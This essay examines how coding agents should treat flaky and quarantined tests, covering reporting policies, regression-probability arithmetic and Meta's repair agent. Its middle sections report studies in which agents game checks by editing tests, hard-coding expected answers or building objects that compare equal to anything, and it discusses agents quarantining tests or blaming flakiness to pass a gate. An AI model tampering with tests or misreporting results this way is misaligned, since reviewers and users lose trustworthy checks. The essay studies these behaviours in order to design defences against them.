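The best reason to hide the results from an agent is that it can't misread a failure it never sees. *Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans*, a July 2026 essay on tianpan.co, describes how a flaky failure can mislead an agent. A developer who knows that a test is unreliable reruns it and moves on. An agent that doesn't know this may edit unrelated code until the test happens to pass, then conclude that its last edit fixed the problem. It may also abandon a correct change, or keep editing and rerunning until its budget runs out. The essay doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

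Hiding the results also means that nobody reacts to a regression only the quarantined test would catch. *Building to the Test* (2026) found that agents built too little of a software library when they couldn't see its tests, and satisfied the tests without delivering the library as requested when they could. That experiment concerned the tests for the whole task, so hiding a few flaky results should do much less harm.

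An advisory label preserves the warning with little downside. The agent learns that the test failed and that the failure won't block the change, so it has less reason to edit code just to make the test pass. The essay accepts either hiding or labelling, on the principle that an agent should never see a result that CI doesn't treat as reliable. But the two policies have very different effects when the test covers code the agent has just edited, because a label at least prompts the agent to look at the failure.

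The agent needs the full history to work out how unusual a failure is. Without it, the agent has to guess from the code, and *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that language models struggle to do this. One reason is that the cause may lie in helper functions outside the test's own code. Logs help, but *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* could find a cause from the test code and CI log for only 42% of a set of 86 flaky end-to-end tests.

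The drawback of giving the agent the full history is that it relies on the agent's judgement, and an agent that needs a passing build has a reason to blame failures on flakiness. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing the three policies, so the choice has to be based on indirect evidence and some arithmetic.

### How likely a failure is to be a regression

Let r be the probability, before the test runs, that the change broke the behaviour the test checks. Let f be the test's flaky failure rate. If a broken test always fails, the probability that a failure is a regression is

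r / (r + (1 − r) f).

After two independent failures, f² replaces f. For a test that flakes 5% of the time, the formula gives:

| Chance that the change broke the behaviour (r) | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, for a test unrelated to the change | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| 2%, for a distant connection | 29% | 89% |
| 20%, for a test of the edited code | 83% | 99% |

The values of r are illustrative, though the lowest is close to the rate at which Google's test targets newly broke after submission, about 1 in 16,000. The same test failure can therefore be almost certainly harmless or very probably a regression, depending on what the agent changed.

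A failure with a 29% probability of being a regression is more likely flaky than not, but it can still be worth investigating. Suppose an investigation takes 10 minutes and a missed regression adds 5 hours of work later. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a regression exceeds 10/300, or about 3%, so the agent should investigate the failure at 29% but not the one at 0.2%.

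The formula's assumptions often fail, usually starting with the assumption that a regression makes the test fail every time. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent introduced a race condition that makes the test fail half the time. One failure then raises the probability of a regression to 17%. If the test passes on a retry, the probability is still about 10%, five times what it was before the test ran.

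Repeated failures may also share a cause, as in the clusters of tests that failed together in open-source Java projects. If a network outage makes 90% of retries fail after a flaky failure, then at r = 2% a second failure raises the probability that the failure is a real regression only from 29% to 31%.

A test's flaky failure rate can also differ between machines. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* argues that researchers should estimate how likely a test is to fail in a given execution environment. If r = 2% and a test flakes 5% of the time in CI but 20% of the time in the agent's slower container, a single failure in the container means a 9% chance of a regression. An agent that used the CI rate would overestimate that chance about threefold.

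Finally, the formula covers only two explanations and omits a possible third, that someone else had already broken the test. The agent can check for this by running the test on the base commit, the version of the code without the agent's change. The essay on agent loops describes this comparison as the most valuable signal a company can give an agent.

### Flaky tests and Meta's repair agent

Meta's experience shows that flaky failures can reach an agent even when a company tries to filter them out. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's agent, which repairs code after a test fails on the main branch. A rule-based program first collects details of the failure, searches for the change responsible and uses past results to try to screen out inconsistent tests.

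The agent, which uses Meta's Llama language models, then chooses one of 15 actions, such as searching the code, editing a file or running the failing tests, and reads the result before choosing the next. When the agent has finished, Meta checks that the test passes, a separate language model judges the quality of the fix, and CI runs its wider checks. An engineer reviews any fix that passes these checks.

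Before deploying the agent, the researchers tried it on 123 past failures that engineers had fixed by changing product code. The agent solved 28.5% of them without feedback from tests and 43.9% with that feedback. The version Meta deployed also received warnings from tools that check code without running it, and solved 42.3%. All these tests failed reliably until the code was right, and feedback from flaky tests would presumably help less.

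From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 fixes. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and accepted 405, or 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed.

The researchers then sorted a sample of 100 comments from engineers into themes. The largest theme, with 47 comments, was that the test was already fixed when the agent published its change. They also mention flaky tests as a factor in this group but don't say how many comments involved them. One reviewer called the failure "almost certainly a flaky test" and preferred to look into the flakiness. The agent had proposed changing code that was probably already correct, which is consistent with the essay on agent loops.

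Meta responded by running each test once more before the agent starts, to confirm that it still fails, and by moving the agent to a more consistent environment. Maddila and colleagues describe the extra run as a deterministic signal of flakiness, which is too strong, because a flaky test can fail again on that run. The chance that it does equals the test's flake rate, which might be 5% for one test and 50% for another. The paper doesn't report how much either measure helped.

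The language model that judged the fixes also missed most of the unacceptable ones. Engineers had labelled 187 of 244 sample fixes unacceptable, and the model rejected only 72 of those. The other 115 would have gone on to the next stage, which is good evidence for keeping a human reviewer.

### How often agents tamper with tests

An agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test or by writing code that satisfies only the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents do this by altering the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed test. Any pass therefore counted as cheating.

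On tasks based on real bugs in open-source projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test was wrong and 54% of the time when tests contradicted each other. On competition-style programming problems with one wrong expected value, it cheated 2.9% of the time. When tests in the real-bug tasks contradicted each other, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing them. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, such as hard-coding an answer for the test's exact input or creating an object that counts as equal to any text.

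These rates show that some agents will break an explicit rule to pass a test. They don't predict how often an agent would tamper with a flaky test, since an honest agent can get past a flaky failure by rerunning the test.

Results for newer models vary widely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested models on programming problems from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of runs when it worked alone. When its instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, it cheated in 30 of 68 runs. Without that sentence, it cheated in 4 of 68, but those agents were also in a team setting, so the comparison is imperfect. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

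*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which covers five agent benchmark suites, found that cheating generally increased from one model release to the next until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. A company therefore needs to measure cheating by the model it uses, under the instructions it gives.

One agent's tampering can also lead others to cheat. In Vaid's experiments, adding one accepted cheat to a team's shared record raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated. A repository full of tests that agents skipped to get changes merged might have a similar effect, though Vaid didn't test this.

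Agents also have difficulty fixing problems that other agents leave behind. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models resisted a teammate's pressure to take an unsafe shortcut in 93% to 98% of tests. But their pass rate fell from 97% to 81% when they took over a task in which a weaker model had cheated on the tests or written a false record.

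### What reduces tampering

Zhong and colleagues found that stricter prompts reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on contradictory programming problems, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks based on real bugs. Hiding the test files brought cheating close to zero but also made agents worse at legitimate tasks. Making the files read-only stopped agents from editing tests without hurting their legitimate work, though they could still write code to suit a particular test.

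Zhong and colleagues also let agents stop and flag a task for a human. On the contradictory tasks based on real bugs, this option reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a similar idea on eight newer models and nine problems with defective checks. Agents could use a tool to report a defect to an independent authority. Some runs also included a written policy against editing test files or hardcoding answers.

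| What the agents had | Runs with tampering or hardcoded answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in the instructions | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

Of the 154 reports agents filed, 153 identified the actual defect, so the reports would have been useful to the tests' maintainers. With both measures in place, 15 of the 19 remaining violations involved edits to test files, which suggests that making those files read-only would add further protection.

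Nine problems are a small sample, and none concerned flaky tests. The tool also came with instructions that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the tool itself may account for only part of the improvement. Even so, this is the best published support for giving agents a way to report problems they can't honestly resolve.

### The policies in five cases

No single policy is best in every situation:

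| Case | Results hidden | Advisory label | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated quarantined test fails | The agent carries on undisturbed | The agent notes the failure and carries on | The agent may spend time on a harmless failure |
| A quarantined test covers the edited code | The agent gets no warning of a regression | The agent knows to investigate | The agent can also tell whether the failure is unusual |
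| An unlisted test fails once | No help, because the test isn't quarantined | No help | The agent can check for earlier failures |
| The agent could pass by quarantining a test | The agent has less evidence to justify it | The policy does not prevent it | Past failures provide an excuse |
| The agent must repair a quarantined test | The agent can't do the work | The agent lacks the evidence it needs | The agent can look for a cause |

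**If an unrelated quarantined test fails,** the agent should leave the code alone. At r = 0.01%, an investigation would almost always be a waste of time, so hiding the result is reasonable as long as CI still stores it. But it is hard to know that the test is unrelated. The shop's email test might depend on a date library that the agent has just edited, even though neither file's name suggests a connection. The build system's dependency record is better evidence than the agent's impression.

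When a quarantined test covers the code an agent is editing, the agent should see the test's history and run the test, even if CI would skip it. Flaky tests can be good at finding faults. In the Chromium study, they were about five times as likely as reliable tests to reveal one.

If a test normally flakes 5% of the time, the agent could rerun it ten times after a failure and treat three or more further failures as a likely regression. Flakiness alone would produce that result 1.2% of the time, while a regression that makes the test fail in half its runs would produce it 95% of the time. The threshold has to depend on the test's normal flake rate, since a test that flakes 30% of the time would fail at least three of ten reruns 62% of the time without any regression. If the test's history is short or comes from different machines, ten runs on the base commit are a better comparison.

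**An unlisted test fails once.** The agent shouldn't assume that the test is reliable just because it isn't on the list. If the test flakes in 0.1% of runs and the change has a 2% chance of breaking it, a single failure has a 95% chance of being a regression. But a suite of 1,000 such tests would have at least one flaky failure in 63% of runs, and most of those tests would be unrelated to any given change. If the change has only a 0.01% chance of breaking an unrelated test with the same flake rate, a failure has about a 9% chance of being a regression.

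Both probabilities justify a rerun and a comparison with the base commit. If the rerun passes, the agent should report both results. The essay on agent loops also recommends recording such retries, but concludes that a pass on identical code means the failure came from the environment. That conclusion is wrong if the agent has introduced a race condition, so changes to code that runs in parallel need more reruns.

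**The agent shouldn't quarantine a test to pass the gate, even if the test really is flaky.** *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies changes to skips, assertions and expected outputs as tampering with the means of judging correctness. Quarantining a test has the same effect as adding a skip, because it removes the check that the agent's code change just failed.

A test's history of failures can make it look legitimate to blame a new failure on flakiness. For example, a test can exceed Brave's 5% threshold even though the agent's own change caused the latest failure.

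An agent assigned to repair a quarantined test needs the test's full history and usually permission to edit it. Results from actual runs are particularly useful. Li and colleagues examined 35 tests that FlakyGuard had fixed and a competing tool had not, and attributed 13 of the competitor's failures to a lack of run-time information.

The agent also has to consider that the product may be at fault. According to the essay on agent loops, Kong, a software company, used agents to fix 12 of its 15 flakiest tests, and two of the tests had exposed real bugs. An agent could also make a test pass by weakening it, as some of FlakyGuard's rejected fixes did, so a reviewer should confirm that the repaired test still fails when someone deliberately breaks the behaviour it checks.

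### Who may quarantine or release a test

An agent judged by whether the build passes benefits whenever a failing test stops blocking the build, even if the test isn't flaky. The test's owner and the product's users bear most of the harm. Developers have the same conflict of interest, but a company may run many agents at once, so a bad rule can remove tests much faster.

The agent that wrote a change shouldn't be able to quarantine any test that the change has to pass. It can request quarantine and attach the results of its reruns, but the decision should belong to the test's owner or to a detection system that uses results from the main branch, which can't include failures caused by the agent's unmerged change. If the request is approved, the change that prompted it should still have to pass the test. Otherwise, the agent would still benefit from asking.

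This could leave a good change stuck while the owner is asleep. Exoneration is better than emergency quarantine because the test keeps checking everyone else's changes and CI makes the decision, so the agent never has to judge its own work. If an urgent change has unclear results, a human who is accountable for the release could override the gate once and record the override.

Datadog requires approval from the agent's user. This is a weaker safeguard than approval from the test's owner, because the user requested the change and probably wants it merged, while the owner has a stronger reason to protect the test.

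The case for separating these roles would be weaker if agents almost never tampered with tests. Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments is only limited evidence of this, because it covers one model and one type of task, and a single sentence in the instructions greatly changed another model's behaviour. Even an honest agent usually has only a few runs from which to judge a test. A company that already has a detection system loses little by letting that system decide.

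The company should enforce the rule through permissions, because an agent may not follow written instructions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports that coding agents tried to cross a forbidden boundary five times in 90 steps. Two of those attempts occurred despite a rules file, and a technical gate blocked all five. The sample is too small to show whether the file had any effect. If the quarantine list is in the repository, the company can create a similar gate by requiring the test owner's approval for any edit to the list.

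Wrongly releasing a test from quarantine does less harm, but an agent judged by how many repairs it completes would gain from releasing tests too early. The agent can request a release, but CI should do the clean runs that the release rule requires, and a human should review the repair. Meta's experience with using a language model as a judge suggests that a second agent can't yet adequately replace that reviewer.

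### A procedure for running, reporting and escalating

The following procedure is for an agent that is making an ordinary change and has not been assigned to repair a flaky test. Published work supports some of the steps, and the others are inferences from the calculations and incentives above. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

| Step | What the agent does | Support |
|---|---|---|
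| 1 | Looks up the tests that cover the code it will edit, including their status and history | Inference from the effect of r and f |
| 2 | Runs those tests after the edit, even if they are in quarantine | Inference, supported by the Chromium study |
| 3 | Reruns a failed test on the same code, up to a limit set in advance | Published practice for retries, including a check before Meta's agent starts; setting the limit in advance is an inference |
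| 4 | Runs the test the same number of times on the base commit | Published practice at Chromium in a simpler form; matching the number of runs is an inference |
| 5 | Compares the error with earlier failures of the same test | Published results for Java tests, without agents |
| 6 | Investigates if the test fails more often than on the base commit or with an unfamiliar error; otherwise leaves the code alone | Inference |
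| 7 | Leaves the tests and their status unchanged | Zhong and colleagues support read-only test files; extending this to quarantine status is an inference |
| 8 | Reports every failure, including any that CI suppressed or that passed on a retry | Inference |
| 9 | Sends unresolved failures to the test's owner through a reporting tool and stops | Gomez and Zhong and colleagues support reporting defective tests; applying this to flaky tests is an inference |

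The limit in step 3 prevents the agent from rerunning a test until it passes and then reporting only the pass. Ten reruns are reasonable for a fast test that covers the edited code, but a test that is slow or distantly related to the edit may justify only two or three.

For the shop's email test, the agent should report that the test failed in 5 of 11 runs with the change and in none of 11 without it, that it normally fails 4% of the time, and that the error message was familiar. A reviewer could then see that the familiar message is weak reassurance. The agent shouldn't summarise this as "all tests pass", even if the merge gate would accept the change. CI should supply the counts where possible, so that the report doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work.

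Escalation works only if owners don't receive too many reports. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a day, and each change edits code covered by three quarantined tests that each flake 5% of the time. The agents would see about 150 flaky failures a day. If they escalated only tests that failed at least three of ten reruns, flakiness alone would produce about two reports a day. An outage could produce many more at once, so the reporting tool should group failures with the same error before it notifies anyone.
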